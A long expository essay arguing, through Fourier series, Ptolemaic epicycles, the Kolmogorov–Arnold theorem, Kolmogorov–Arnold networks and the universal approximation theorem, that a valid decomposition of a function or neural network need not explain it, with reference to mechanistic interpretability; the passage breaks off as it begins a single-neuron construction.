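# Universal Decomposition Theorems and Why a Valid Decomposition Need Not Be an Explanation

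## What does a decomposition theorem promise, and what does an explanation add?

A decomposition of a function is a combination of parts that reproduces it, either exactly or to within a stated error. A universal decomposition theorem guarantees that every function in a very broad class has a decomposition of one given form. In the best-known case, which grew out of Joseph Fourier's work on heat in the early nineteenth century, the parts are waves. In other theorems, they are powers of the input, artificial neurons (the universal approximation theorems), or functions of a single variable (a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s).

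These theorems bear on any attempt to understand a complicated system by taking it apart. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability routinely do this to work out how trained neural networks produce their outputs, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) counts the choice of parts among the field's core open problems. A decomposition can be valid without being explanatory. It is valid if its parts reproduce the original to within the stated error. It is explanatory if it also distinguishes this function or network from others and supports correct predictions about new inputs or about changes to the parts.

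### Functions, networks and bases

A function is a rule that assigns one output to each input. A neural network is a function that people assemble from many copies of one small operation, which Charles (2018), in *Interpreting Deep Learning*, writes in a single line:

xᵢ(n) = f( wᵢ(n) · xᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ(n) )

Here i is the layer's index, n is the neuron's index within that layer, and xᵢ₋₁ is the list of numbers from the previous layer. The neuron multiplies each of those numbers by a weight, adds up the products, adds an offset b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function f. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. A common choice for f is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Adding the outputs of two ReLU neurons can give the absolute value of a number, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). In a large network, a training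 procedure sets the weights by adjusting them in small steps to reduce the network's errors on examples. The transformer, the design behind current language models, splits text into short pieces and keeps a list of activations for each piece. Some of its layers move information between pieces, and others apply neurons to each piece separately.

A basis is a fixed set of building blocks for expanding something. The pair (3, 5) is 3 times (1, 0) plus 5 times (0, 1). It is also 4 times (1, 1) minus 1 times (1, −1). Both bases work for every pair of numbers, so working for (3, 5) is no reason to prefer either. Likewise, one can expand the activations of a network's layer neuron by neuron or along any other complete set of directions.

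### The central argument

The argument against reading too much into a decomposition theorem is short:

1. Every function in some class C has a decomposition of form D. (This is the theorem.)
2. So having a decomposition of form D is common to all members of C.
3. What is common to all members of C cannot tell one member from another.
4. So whatever is informative about a particular member must lie in properties of its parts that other members lack.

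The mathematics is in Step 1, and the rest is nearly trivial. The conclusion is also modest. It is compatible with the parts being very informative, and membership of C can be worth knowing when C is narrow. But the theorems at issue apply to very broad classes, such as all continuous functions on a bounded region, so membership rules out little that anyone took seriously.

The parts of a decomposition often determine the function completely, but so does a table of the function's values, which nobody would call an explanation. Rewriting the table as a decomposition loses no information, and whether it reveals a pattern that was hard to see before depends on the function.

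People seem prone to this mistake with neural networks. Charles surveyed the theory of the time and found networks interpreted as procedures for finding sparse codes, wavelet transforms, renormalization from physics, tensor decompositions and much else, usually in line with the proposer's background. Charles compared this to a Rorschach test and found it unsurprising, given that networks can approximate arbitrary functions. Having several interpretations is not a problem in itself. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity, has at least three separate derivations, as Charles points out, but it is simple enough that people can check each one, whereas interpretations of deep networks mostly lack such a check.

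### Eight numbers

A case small enough to work by hand makes the argument concrete. Take any eight numbers x₀, …, x₇. Their discrete Fourier transform is another list of eight, the coefficients

X_k = Σₙ xₙ e^(−2πikn/8), for k = 0, …, 7,

where e^(iθ) is the point at angle θ on the unit circle in the complex plane, and k counts how many turns a wave makes across the eight positions. The original numbers come back from

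xₙ = (1/8) Σ_k X_k e^(2πikn/8).

The recovery is exact for every list whatever. Substitute the first formula into the second, and the waves cancel except where the positions match.

We can compare two lists. The first is a cosine sampled at eight evenly spaced points, xₙ = cos(2πn/8), which gives 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1, −0.71, 0, 0.71. The second is the first eight digits of π: 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6. The sizes of their coefficients are as follows.

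| k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Digits of π | 31 | 8.3 | 3.6 | 11.2 | 3 | 11.2 | 3.6 | 8.3 |

Both decompositions are valid. The cosine needs two non-zero coefficients, while the digits need all eight. Random numbers usually need all eight too, because a coefficient is zero only when the eight numbers satisfy an exact equation, which has probability zero for draws from a continuous distribution such as the bell curve. So the existence of the transform rules out no list, while "only X₁ and X₇ are non-zero" rules out almost every list. Running the same analysis on random data is called a null comparison. Here it shows that having only two non-zero coefficients is a property of the cosine and isn't guaranteed by the theorem.

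If the recovery formula is used to predict a ninth number, it always returns the first number again. This gives the correct next value for the cosine, which is 1, but for π it gives 3 when the next digit is 5. Whether the prediction succeeds depends on whether the source repeats every eight steps, which the theorem does not address.

The number of coefficients also depends on the basis. Someone who had already seen the digits could build a new basis with the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 as its first element. The digits would then need one coefficient, and the cosine would probably need all eight. A small number of parts is therefore informative only if the basis was chosen before looking at the data or has some independent support.

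### Circles on circles

Long before Fourier, Greek astronomers from Apollonius and Hipparchus to Ptolemy in the second century CE described the motions of the heavens as combinations of steady circular motions. *A primer on Fourier Series* (2025) presents this idea as a direct counterpart of Fourier's. In the simplest version, a planet moves around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves around a larger one, the deferent.

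Norwood Russell Hanson (1960), in *The Mathematical Power of Epicyclical Astronomy*, wanted to defend this technique against historians who thought it too feeble for its task. Write positions in the plane as complex numbers. A point moving steadily round a circle has position a·e^(ikt), where the size of a is the radius and k is the speed, negative for backward motion. Each further epicycle adds one more term of the same form:

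z(t) = a₁e^(ik₁t) + a₂e^(ik₂t) + … + aₙe^(ikₙt)

This is a Fourier sum. If an orbit repeats and is a continuous curve of finite length, its Fourier series converges uniformly, so for any error ε > 0, finitely many circles can trace a path that stays within ε of the planet at every moment. Hanson's showpiece is a square orbit. Tracing a square at constant speed requires a main circle of radius 1, an epicycle of radius 1/9 turning backwards three times as fast, another of radius 1/25 turning forwards five times as fast, and so on. The corners sharpen as more circles are added. Hanson extended the result to a large class of orbits that never exactly repeat.

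Even a square path, which no planet follows, could be written as a sum of circles, so we learn nothing about Mars from the fact that its path can be written that way.

The circles are not unique either. Gallavotti (2008) notes in *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov* that different arrangements can produce the same motion, and the history of lunar models shows why this matters. Ptolemy's model was a valid decomposition of the Moon's positions in the sky, which it was fitted to, but it was badly wrong about the Moon's distance from the Earth. With Ptolemy's values, that distance would vary so much that the Moon's apparent size should change far more than it does. This worried Copernicus, who put a second epicycle on the first and got positions essentially as good as Ptolemy's.

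Hanson's theorem allows astronomers to add circles whenever the data disagree with their model, but ancient and medieval astronomers didn't do this. Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, cites an encyclopedia article that claimed forty to sixty epicycles per planet by the thirteenth century, and calls this picture a latter-day myth. Gingerich recomputed the Alfonsine Tables, the thirteenth-century tables still in use around 1500, and found that they used Ptolemy's model, with a single epicycle for each outer planet and almost all of his numbers. For motion in longitude, Ptolemy used 15 circles and Copernicus 18. The essay *From Kepler to Ptolemy 1* calls the idea of Ptolemy as an early Fourier analyst "Good math, bad history" and traces it to an over-simplified reading of Hanson.

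According to *Epicycles, eccentrics, and ellipses*, an analysis of what models built from circles could achieve, fairly simple extensions of these models, some with one or two extra epicycles, would have fit Tycho Brahe's observations, the data Johannes Kepler worked from. Kepler's own theory was far more accurate than earlier ones, a nearly hundredfold improvement according to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Johannes Kepler* (2008). But if models built from circles could also have fit Tycho's data, accuracy alone does not distinguish Kepler's theory from them.

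Kepler replaced the circles with an ellipse that has the Sun at one focus, and the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Two circles are enough to draw an ellipse, but matching Kepler's timing as well takes infinitely many. For a nearly circular orbit, the circles shrink fast, so a handful gives a good approximation. *Teaching and Fourier Series*, a blog post by a lecturer in the subject, calls the Fourier form of such an orbit perfectly valid but prefers the closed formula because it is more compact and closer to the physics. Kepler also wanted a physical account, though the details of his were mostly wrong. Gingerich (2011), in *Kepler and the laws of nature*, considers bringing physics into astronomy Kepler's most fundamental contribution, and McMullin (1998), in *Kepler, Johannes (1571–1630)*, credits him with the notion of forces between Sun and planet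 that depend on distance.

Isaac Newton got them right, to a very good approximation. Suppose the Sun's pull gives a planet at distance r an acceleration K/r², with the same K for every planet. A circular orbit of period T requires an acceleration of 4π²r/T². Equating the two gives T² = 4π²r³/K, which is Kepler's rule that the square of the period is proportional to the cube of the distance. Newton noticed this connection in the 1660s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaac Newton*. We can also use the relation to calculate the periods of orbits nobody has observed. In Gallavotti's example, Jupiter's orbit has twice its actual radius, so its year would be 2^(3/2), or about 2.8, times as long, which is about 34 Earth years instead of 12. In a sum of circles fitted to the real Jupiter, the radius and speed are separate parameters, so doubling the radius doesn't determine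 the new speed. Newton's theory also gave a quantitative account of how the planets disturb one another, as Schliesser points out in *Newton's Principia*.

### Three accounts of explanation

Philosophers of science have tried to state what the circles lacked, and they disagree.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), James Woodward holds that an explanation must answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". It needs a generalization, E = f(C), that stays true when someone intervenes to change the cause C. The generalization gives the effect E for the actual value of C, as well as what E would have been for other values. For example, Coulomb's law and the shape of a long charged wire give the strength of the electric field around the wire, and the same law gives the field if someone bends the wire into a loop. The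 wire's colour is not part of the explanation because changing it would not change the field.

A decomposition alone lets us compute how the sum would change if we altered a coefficient, such as X₃ in the eight-number example. Woodward would say we still lack assurance that X₃ corresponds to something in the system whose change would have the computed effect. The digits of π contain no such thing.

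Philip Kitcher (1989), in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, holds that science explains by unification, deriving many conclusions from a few patterns of argument used repeatedly. He also requires these patterns to be stringent, meaning that they place real demands on the arguments that fit them, since a pattern with no demands would admit any argument. "It is a sum of circles" covers every orbit with one pattern, but it isn't stringent enough to explain them. It places almost no demands on an orbit, because a sum of circles can represent any possible orbit, even a square one. Newton's pattern covers planets, moons and falling stones, yet it rules out most of the motions that sums of circles can produce.

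Kitcher gives no general recipe for weighing stringency against coverage, so intermediate cases require judgment. Another worry is that unification may not capture the direction of explanation. Newtonian mechanics lets one derive the planets' present motions from their future ones as economically as their future motions from their present ones, yet most people would call only the forward derivation an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* treats this as a serious difficulty for the view that causal order derives from unification.

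Carl Craver holds that an explanation must describe a mechanism, and he uses Ptolemy as a stock example of prediction without explanation. *When mechanistic models explain* argues that a model explains when its components correspond to real components of the system, organized as they are in the system. A model whose parts merely could produce the behaviour shows how the system possibly works, not how it actually works. Craver's main example is the equation that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the electrical pulse in a nerve cell. One of its terms, m³h, describes the flow of sodium into the cell. The term can be read as three particles that must open a gate and a fourth that can block it, but Hodgkin and Huxley warned that the equation's fit was not evidence for this reading, since equations of a very different form would probably have fit as well. Researchers learned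 what regulates the flow only later, when they found the protein channels in the membrane. By this standard, a bare decomposition is even further from an explanation than Hodgkin and Huxley were in 1952, since they already knew that a flow of ions produces the pulse.

Craver's demand may be too strong as a general rule. Several philosophers hold that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. Newton's theory of gravity remained in dispute for most of the eighteenth century, largely because it gave no mechanism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*. Craver allows that some explanations may not be mechanistic. For neural networks, though, the demand is unusually easy to act on, because anyone who has the weights can read every activation, change it and run the network again.

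Doing so need not single out one correct set of parts. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a "One True Decomposition", on the grounds that biologists study the same organism at the level of molecules, cells and organs without treating one level as the real one. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. That seems right as far as it goes, but it states the goal and leaves open which checkable properties of the parts would get anyone there. The main candidates are:

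- Smoothness: the parts have derivatives, so that small changes in the input have small and regular effects.
- Short description: it takes few bits to write down the parts, their settings and the rule that combines them.
- Sparsity: only a few parts are non-zero, either overall or on any one input.
- Stability: the parts stay nearly the same when the data, the noise or the random starting point of training changes.
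- Match under intervention: changing a part has the same effect in the decomposition as changing its counterpart has in the network.
- Human-tractability: a person can follow the parts and their combination well enough to use them.

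## Why does the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem reveal so little about a function?

The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem guarantees even more than the Fourier theorems do. It decomposes every continuous function of several variables on a box exactly, into a number of parts that depends only on the number of variables. The parts are extremely rough, so the theorem is a good test of the first condition on the list, smoothness.

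### Hilbert's thirteenth problem

The theorem grew out of a question that David Hilbert posed in 1900. Every equation of the seventh degree reduces to the form x⁷ + ax³ + bx² + cx + 1 = 0, so its solution depends on three numbers, a, b and c. Hilbert asked whether one could build this solution by plugging continuous functions of two variables into one another. He expected the answer to be no, as Dzhenzher (2026) recounts in *Kolmogorov-Arnold stability for discontinuous functions*. In 1957 Arnold showed that functions of two variables suffice for every continuous function of three. Kolmogorov went further in the same year and got down to functions of one variable, combined only by addition:

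f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q( φ_{q,1}(x₁) + φ_{q,2}(x₂) + … + φ_{q,n}(xₙ) ), for q = 1, …, 2n+1.

The decomposition uses n(2n+1) inner functions φ and 2n+1 outer functions Φ, all continuous. For two variables, that is ten inner functions and five outer ones.

The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem reveals little about a function f mainly because the inner functions are chosen before f. As Ismailov (2024) stresses in *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature*, the inner functions are universal. They are fixed once for each number of variables n, and only the outer functions depend on f. The same ten inner functions therefore work for x + y, for xy and for the height of a mountain range at map position (x, y), so inspecting them doesn't show which of these functions is being represented.

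*A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Noorizadegan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how later mathematicians compressed the formula. George Lorentz replaced the 2n+1 outer functions with a single one in 1962, and David Sprecher generated all the inner functions by shifting and rescaling a single one in 1965. Yaki Sternfeld showed that the sum cannot have fewer than 2n+1 terms. In the compressed version, a mountain range and a product differ only in the curve Φ, which is the table of values from the previous section in a new format.

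### How the proof works

The proof takes only a few lines if we don't require continuity. *The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2020) gives a version that interleaves digits. Take x = 0.314 and y = 0.271. Spread out the digits of x to get 0.30104, spread out those of y and shift them by one place to get 0.020701, and add. The sum is 0.321741, with the digits of x in the odd decimal places and those of y in the even places. Each spreading step is a function of one variable. Define an outer function g that recovers x and y from this sum and returns f(x, y). This works for any f and needs only one outer function.

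Kolmogorov had to keep everything continuous, which is harder because no continuous function can give every point of a square its own number. He therefore used several imperfect codes at once, each of which gives some different points the same number.

1. Cut each axis into short intervals with narrow gaps between them. This divides the square into small blocks separated by roads, and Arnold called such a layout a town, according to Actor and Knepley (2017), in *An Algorithm for Computing Lipschitz Inner Functions in Kolmogorov's Superposition Theorem*.
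2. Make five towns, shifted so that the gaps never line up. Any one coordinate falls into a gap in at most one town. A point has two coordinates, so it lies on a road in at most two towns and inside a block in at least three.
3. For each town, choose inner functions that are nearly constant on each interval, with values spaced so that their sum gives each block its own small range of numbers.
4. Now bring in f. On each block's range, set the outer function to one third of the value of f somewhere in that block. Three towns then contribute almost exactly f between them. The other two can each add an error of at most a third of the maximum size of f.
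5. The total error is now at most about two thirds of that maximum. Treat the error as a new function, repeat step 4 with finer blocks, and add the result to the outer function. After ten rounds, about 2% of the original maximum is left, and in the limit nothing is.

For n variables, the factor of two thirds becomes n/(n+1). *Kolmogorov-Arnold against bounded translations* (Dzhenzher, 2026) works out one such round explicitly, with piecewise linear inner functions.

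The target f does not appear until step 4. Freedman (2024), in *The Proof of Kolmogorov-Arnold May Illuminate NN Learning*, considers this the striking feature of the proof, since the inner functions only set up the search for the outer one. Suitable inner maps are dense among all continuous maps of the right dimensions, so an arbitrarily small change can make any such map suitable.

### Multiplying two numbers

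The product xy shows how little the theorem's decomposition adds. Two short formulas build xy from addition and functions of one variable:

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

xy = exp( log(x+1) + log(y+1) ) − x − y − 1

Expanding the squares in the first formula cancels everything except 4xy. In the second, the exponential gives (x+1)(y+1) = xy + x + y + 1, and the remaining terms subtract x + y + 1. The blog post *Decomposing functions of many variables to functions of one variable* uses the second formula as its example. With x = 0.3 and y = 0.5, the first formula gives (0.64 − 0.04)/4 and the second gives 1.95 − 1.8, which both equal 0.15.

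Each formula has the shape the theorem describes, with two outer functions instead of five, and all its parts have derivatives of every order on the unit square. Both formulas are also informative. The first lets anyone with a table of squares multiply by adding and subtracting, and the second is the principle behind logarithm tables and slide rules.

The digit code instead leaves the multiplication unanalysed inside the outer function, which takes 0.321741, separates it into 0.314 and 0.271, and multiplies them. This outer function also jumps at 0.5, although xy has no jumps. The code 0.5 stands for x = 0.5 and y = 0, whose product is 0, while codes just below it, such as 0.499999, stand for x and y close to 0.5 and 1, whose product is close to 0.5. Schmidt-Hieber shows that with binary digits, even the function that returns its inputs unchanged gets an outer function that jumps at every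 code with a finite binary expansion.

The two short formulas already show that a decomposition into one-variable functions isn't unique. In fact there are infinitely many smooth ones, since for any positive number c,

xy = exp( log(x+c) + log(y+c) ) − cx − cy − c².

### The price in smoothness

Anatoli Vitushkin showed in 1954 that when a function is decomposed into functions of fewer variables, the parts cannot always be as smooth as the original. *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning* (Poggio and Girosi, 1989) sets out his results. For every r, some functions of two or more variables with r continuous derivatives cannot be represented by any combination of functions of fewer variables with r continuous derivatives. Vitushkin measured the simplicity of a class of functions by a ratio, roughly the number of derivatives divided by the number of variables. Functions from a class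 with a higher ratio cannot represent everything in a class with a lower one. For example, the ratio is 1 for functions of three variables with three derivatives and 3 for functions of one variable with three derivatives, so the one-variable functions cannot represent all the three-variable ones.

In this sense Hilbert's hunch was sound. Poggio and Girosi say his conjecture failed because he used the wrong measure of complexity, counting variables but ignoring smoothness. Kolmogorov's theorem reduces the number of variables by using functions that are less smooth.

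Actor and Knepley describe a later result by Vitushkin and Gennadi Henkin. If the inner functions are a fixed finite set of continuously differentiable functions, the functions that can be represented form a nowhere dense set, even when the outer functions can be any continuous functions. Near any continuous function, there is therefore a whole region of functions that cannot be represented this way. The functions left out include at least one polynomial.

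In a counterexample by Actor and Knepley, staircase-shaped inner functions give every block its own number at each level of refinement, as step 3 requires. As the steps shrink, though, the staircases flatten into straight lines, and the inner sum becomes x + √2·y, which equals 1/2 at both (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/(2√2)). These points lie in different blocks, but any outer function must return the same value for both. The inner functions in a valid proof avoid this by keeping steps within steps at every scale.

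The inner functions needn't be as wild as Kolmogorov's originals. Buma Fridman showed in 1967 that they can be chosen to be Lipschitz with constant 1, meaning that the output never changes by more than the input does. Such functions have a derivative at almost every point, but it isn't helpful. In Freedman's account, for two variables, three of the five inner sums have zero derivative in every direction at almost every point. They are still staircases, and their flat steps differ from place to place.

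All of this concerns exact representation. *Explicit Construction of Approximate Kolmogorov Superpositions with C2 Smoothness* (2025) instead constructs approximate representations, using inner and outer functions with two continuous derivatives.

### Irrelevant or relevant?

In 1987 Robert Hecht-Nielsen pointed out that Kolmogorov's formula looks like a neural network with two hidden layers, and suggested that it could justify such networks. Girosi and Poggio (1989) replied with *Representation Properties of Networks*, subtitled "Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Irrelevant". Their longer memo of the same year gives two reasons. First, the theorem's inner functions are highly non-smooth, but a network needs smooth units to generalize from examples and withstand noise. Second, a learnable network has fixed units with adjustable parameters, whereas the theorem requires a new outer function for each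 f. That outer function takes at least as many bits to write down as f itself.

Věra Kůrková settled for approximation. Her paper *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant* (1991) pointed out that the proof needs the one-variable functions to take prescribed values on only finitely many intervals at each stage. Sums of sigmoids, the S-shaped functions that networks of the time used, can do this to any accuracy, so both layers can consist of ordinary units with ordinary parameters. Other proofs had already shown that one hidden layer was enough for approximation, but they did little to explain how to build the network. Kůrková's construction gave an upper estimate of its size. For n inputs, it needs at most nm(m+1) units in the first hidden layer and m²(m+1)ⁿ in the second, where m grows with the required accuracy and with how quickly f varies. With four inputs and m = 10, that is 440 units in the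 first layer and about 1.5 million in the second.

Kůrková was right that the theorem can guide the construction of networks, and the roughness objection is much weaker once a small error is acceptable. The objection about bits still holds, because the number and values of the parameters in Kůrková's outer function depend on f and contain all the information specific to it.

Schmidt-Hieber's reformulation makes this easier to see. He encodes the binary digits of the inputs as a base-three number that uses only 0s and 2s. This leaves gaps between codes, so nearby codes always come from nearby points, and the outer function inherits some smoothness from f. For instance, if f is a Lipschitz function of two variables, the outer function's values at two codes a distance δ apart differ by at most a constant times δ^0.32. The inner function is discontinuous, but a deep ReLU network can approximate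 it well. On this reading, the theorem describes a deep network in which most layers compute the digit code, which is the same for every target function.

Converting many variables into one doesn't reduce the total number of parameters needed, either. Standard approximation schemes need on the order of m^d parameters to approximate a Lipschitz function of d variables to an error of order 1/m. For ten variables and m = 10, m^d is ten billion. Schmidt-Hieber aimed to match this number.

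### Every function whatsoever

The original theorem assumes that f is continuous. Ismailov reports a generalization without this condition. With the same kind of continuous inner functions and a single outer function, the formula holds for every function on the box, including discontinuous and unbounded ones. The outer function can be continuous if f is, but it has jumps if f has jumps and is unbounded if f is unbounded.

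Ismailov uses this to correct a popular interpretation of the theorem, that addition is the only true function of several variables. The generalization supports this claim, but the original theorem doesn't, because it doesn't cover operations such as division.

The extension is a mathematical gain, but it makes the theorem less informative about f. Class C from the previous section now includes every function, so knowing that f belongs to C rules nothing out. We also can't always write down the outer function. Dzhenzher's proof for unbounded functions relies on Zorn's lemma, which guarantees that certain objects exist without giving a way to construct them.

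### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

In 2024 the theorem came back into fashion. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, proposed Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, or KANs. In place of the weights and the fixed nonlinear function of an ordinary network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), each connection in a KAN carries its own adjustable curve, and the nodes only add:

x_{l+1,j} = Σᵢ φ_{l,j,i}(x_{l,i})

Here l indexes the layers, i the nodes in one layer, and j the nodes in the next. Each curve φ is a spline, a chain of short polynomial pieces joined smoothly. The theorem's formula for two variables is a KAN of shape [2, 5, 1], with two inputs, five sums, and one output.

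Liu and colleagues gave up the theorem's guarantee. Training adjusts all the curves, so none of them is universal, and the curves are smooth, so Vitushkin's results apply. But the network can have any width and depth. Their own approximation theorem assumes that f has an exact representation as a KAN with sufficiently smooth curves. Cubic splines on G grid intervals can then approximate f with an error of at most C/G⁴. Doubling G cuts this bound by a factor of 16, whatever the number of variables, although C depends on the representation. They justify the assumption by arguing that most functions in science are smooth and built sparsely from simple pieces.

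Extra depth can help keep the curves smooth. The function exp(sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²)) has a KAN with three layers of smooth curves, but may not have one with only the two layers the theorem uses.

Liu and colleagues demonstrate interpretability on data from f(x, y) = exp(sin(πx) + y²). They train a [2, 5, 1] network with a penalty that pushes curves towards zero, then prune four of the five middle nodes, which turn out to be useless. The three remaining curves look like a sine, a square and an exponential, so the user sets them to those formulas and trains the few remaining numbers. The result is exp(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x)), which is correct. The demonstration succeeds, but on a function that Liu and colleagues knew to have a smooth, small KAN. They also tried 15 special functions from mathematics and physics for which nobody knew of such a form. For the Jacobian elliptic functions,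 for example, the best KAN had a test error of 0.00013, compared with 0.00065 for the MLP.

Losing the guarantee helps explanation, because a form that only some functions have can be used to distinguish them from the rest. Samadi, Müller and Schuppert (2024), in *Smooth Kolmogorov Arnold networks enabling structural knowledge representation*, argue that no smooth KAN of fixed shape can represent every smooth function of three or more variables. The number of independent p-th derivatives of such a function grows at least as fast as p², while the number of quantities in the KAN that determine them grows only in proportion to p.

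They also ran a small experiment with standard regression models in place of splines. One model received x₁ and x₂ and returned a single number, another did the same for y₁ and y₂, and a third combined the two numbers. This structure learned z = x₁²x₂ + y₁y₂² well but failed on z′ = x₁y₁y₂ + x₁x₂y₂. Because x₁ and x₂ affect the output only through one shared number, the ratio of the output's partial derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ cannot depend on y₁ or y₂. For z the ratio is 2x₂/x₁, which meets this condition, but for z′ it is (x₂ + y₁)/x₁, which changes with y₁. The good fit on z is therefore evidence about how z is put together, whereas the Kolmogorov–Arnold formula would have fitted both functions.

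### What KANs have delivered

Published comparisons often find KANs more accurate than plain MLPs, but the results are mixed. In a collection by Noorizadegan and colleagues, 21 of the 26 entries on solving differential equations report higher accuracy for the KAN-based method, four report a tie, and in one the outcome depends on the problem. Many of the KANs trained more slowly, in one case by a factor of ten. In fitting functions, one study found KANs at least as good as MLPs on noisy data but no better on non-smooth targets, as one would expect of smooth splines. Noorizadegan and colleagues warn that comparisons designed to be fair often contradict one another, partly because results depend on which building blocks replace the splines.

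*An Interpretable AI Framework to Disentangle Self-Interacting and Cold Dark Matter* (2025) applied a KAN to galaxy clusters and then fitted a formula to every active node, with R² (the share of the variation that a fit accounts for) above 0.99 each time. A high R² shows that a formula can stand in for the curve on the data at hand, but not that it is the right formula or that it will hold outside the range of that data. Smooth curves on short intervals are easy to fit, even with the wrong formula. A straight line, for example, fits the sine function between 0 and 1 with an R² of 0.995.

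Language models are a harder test. Alves (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, put KAN layers into a six-layer model with about 10 million parameters and reconstructed all 884,736 curves in those layers. By his measure, 87.8% were clearly nonlinear and only 0.4% were inactive. He could remove the least active 20–25% with almost no loss in performance, but ordinary MLP layers tolerated similar pruning. Over ten training runs with different random seeds, the KAN variants had no consistent advantage over strong MLPs on two language benchmarks.

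One can plot every part of this decomposition as a smooth curve. Yet 884,736 curves, nearly all of them in use, do not explain how the model chooses a word. In the toy example, the explanation came from the pruning, which left three curves. Liu and colleagues left large-scale tasks to future work, a limitation that *Singularity Formation* (2026) repeats. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls KANs' structure more interpretable, but adds that they cost more to train and that nobody has convincingly shown them to work at the scale of large language models.

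### Kolmogorov–Arnold stability

Recent work examines whether the theorem is stable. Here, "stable" means that if a known continuous and reversible map distorts the hidden layer (the values the inner functions produce), a new outer function can still recover f. Dzhenzher and Freedman showed in 2025 that one set of inner functions makes this possible for every continuous f and every distortion on a countable list fixed in advance. Dzhenzher has since extended the result to discontinuous and unbounded f.

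This isn't stability in the sense of the previous section's list, because the theorem guarantees only that some suitable outer function exists, and that function may change completely with each distortion. The result therefore makes the decomposition more universal without making it more informative.

Dzhenzher's result on bounded translations comes closer to the ordinary meaning. It covers distortions that shift each hidden value by at most a known amount, and a single outer function works for all of them unchanged, but the representation is only approximate. With n variables and m terms in the sum, the error is at most n/(m−n) times the maximum size of f, plus an amount that finer blocks can make small. For two variables and the usual five terms, the first part of this bound is two thirds of the maximum, which is not much better than guessing zero everywhere. Reducing it to 1% takes 202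 terms.

### What smoothness rules out

If the parts must have continuous derivatives and the representation must be exact, no fixed set of inner functions can work for every target function. These requirements rule out digit codes and endless staircases. Whether a smooth decomposition of a given shape exists then depends on the function, as z and z′ illustrate.

Requiring the parts to be smooth is a much weaker condition when a small error is allowed. Polynomials are smooth, and they can approximate any continuous function on a box as closely as desired. Kůrková's networks consist entirely of smooth sigmoids, and they can approximate Kolmogorov's staircase functions as closely as desired by using many steep sigmoids. People always compare trained networks with their decompositions to some finite accuracy, so the smoothness of the parts means little without a limit on how steep they are and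 how many there are.

Even exact smoothness doesn't determine which of the formulas for xy a network uses to multiply two numbers. It gives no reason to think that the network uses squares rather than logarithms, or one value of c rather than another.

The smoothness condition can also reject good explanations. A thermostat that switches the heating on below 19 degrees has a simple, accurate description that includes a jump. The ReLU has no derivative at zero, so a strict version of the condition would exclude the earlier two-neuron formula for |x|, even though it describes exactly what those neurons do.

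## Does having few parts make a decomposition simple?

Smooth parts can approximate any continuous function if there are enough of them, so an obvious remedy is to limit their number. The universal approximation theorem is a good test of this idea because its parts are all copies of one neuron and are easy to count.

### The universal approximation theorem

A network with one hidden layer of N neurons computes

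G(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ σ(wᵢ · x − θᵢ), for i = 1, …, N.

Here x is the list of inputs and σ is the activation function, the fixed nonlinear function inside every neuron. The weights wᵢ, thresholds θᵢ and coefficients cᵢ are adjustable. For any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and any error ε > 0, the theorem guarantees that some N and some settings of these parameters keep G(x) within ε of f(x) everywhere in the region.

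*Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Cybenko, 1989) proved this for every continuous sigmoid, meaning a continuous σ that approaches 0 far to the left and 1 far to the right. Hornik (1991) extended it to every σ that is continuous, bounded and not constant. *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* (Leshno, Lin and colleagues, 1993) then showed that a continuous σ works if and only if it is not a polynomial. Polynomials fail because adding neurons cannot raise the degree. If σ has degree 3, any sum of neurons is a polynomial of degree at most 3, so it can't get arbitrarily close to |x| however many neurons are used.

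Cybenko's proof is by contradiction. It assumes that the sums of neurons stay at least a fixed distance from some continuous function. By standard results in functional analysis, the points of the region can then be weighted, with positive and negative weights that are not all zero, so that every possible neuron averages to zero. Cybenko shows that no such weighting exists for sigmoids. The proof does not construct a network or limit the number of neurons or the size of the network's weights.

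The theorem does explain why the form of such a network's formula doesn't prevent it from doing a task. Before it, researchers had only examples and special cases of the regions that a network with one hidden layer could separate. Cybenko showed that for any reasonable division of the inputs into finitely many classes, some network gives the right class for all but an arbitrarily small share of the inputs. If a network fails at such a task, the cause is therefore its size, its training or its data.

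But the theorem doesn't establish how large the network must be, how training could find the weights, or how a trained network does its task. It applies equally to a network that recognizes cows by their shape and to one that recognizes them just as well by the grass behind them.

### One neuron for any curve

Whether greater accuracy requires more neurons depends on the activation function, though textbooks usually present the extra neurons as necessary. Ismailov shows that with a suitable activation function σ, a single neuron can approximate every continuous function of one variable as closely as desired. The construction below is for functions on the interval from 0 to 1.

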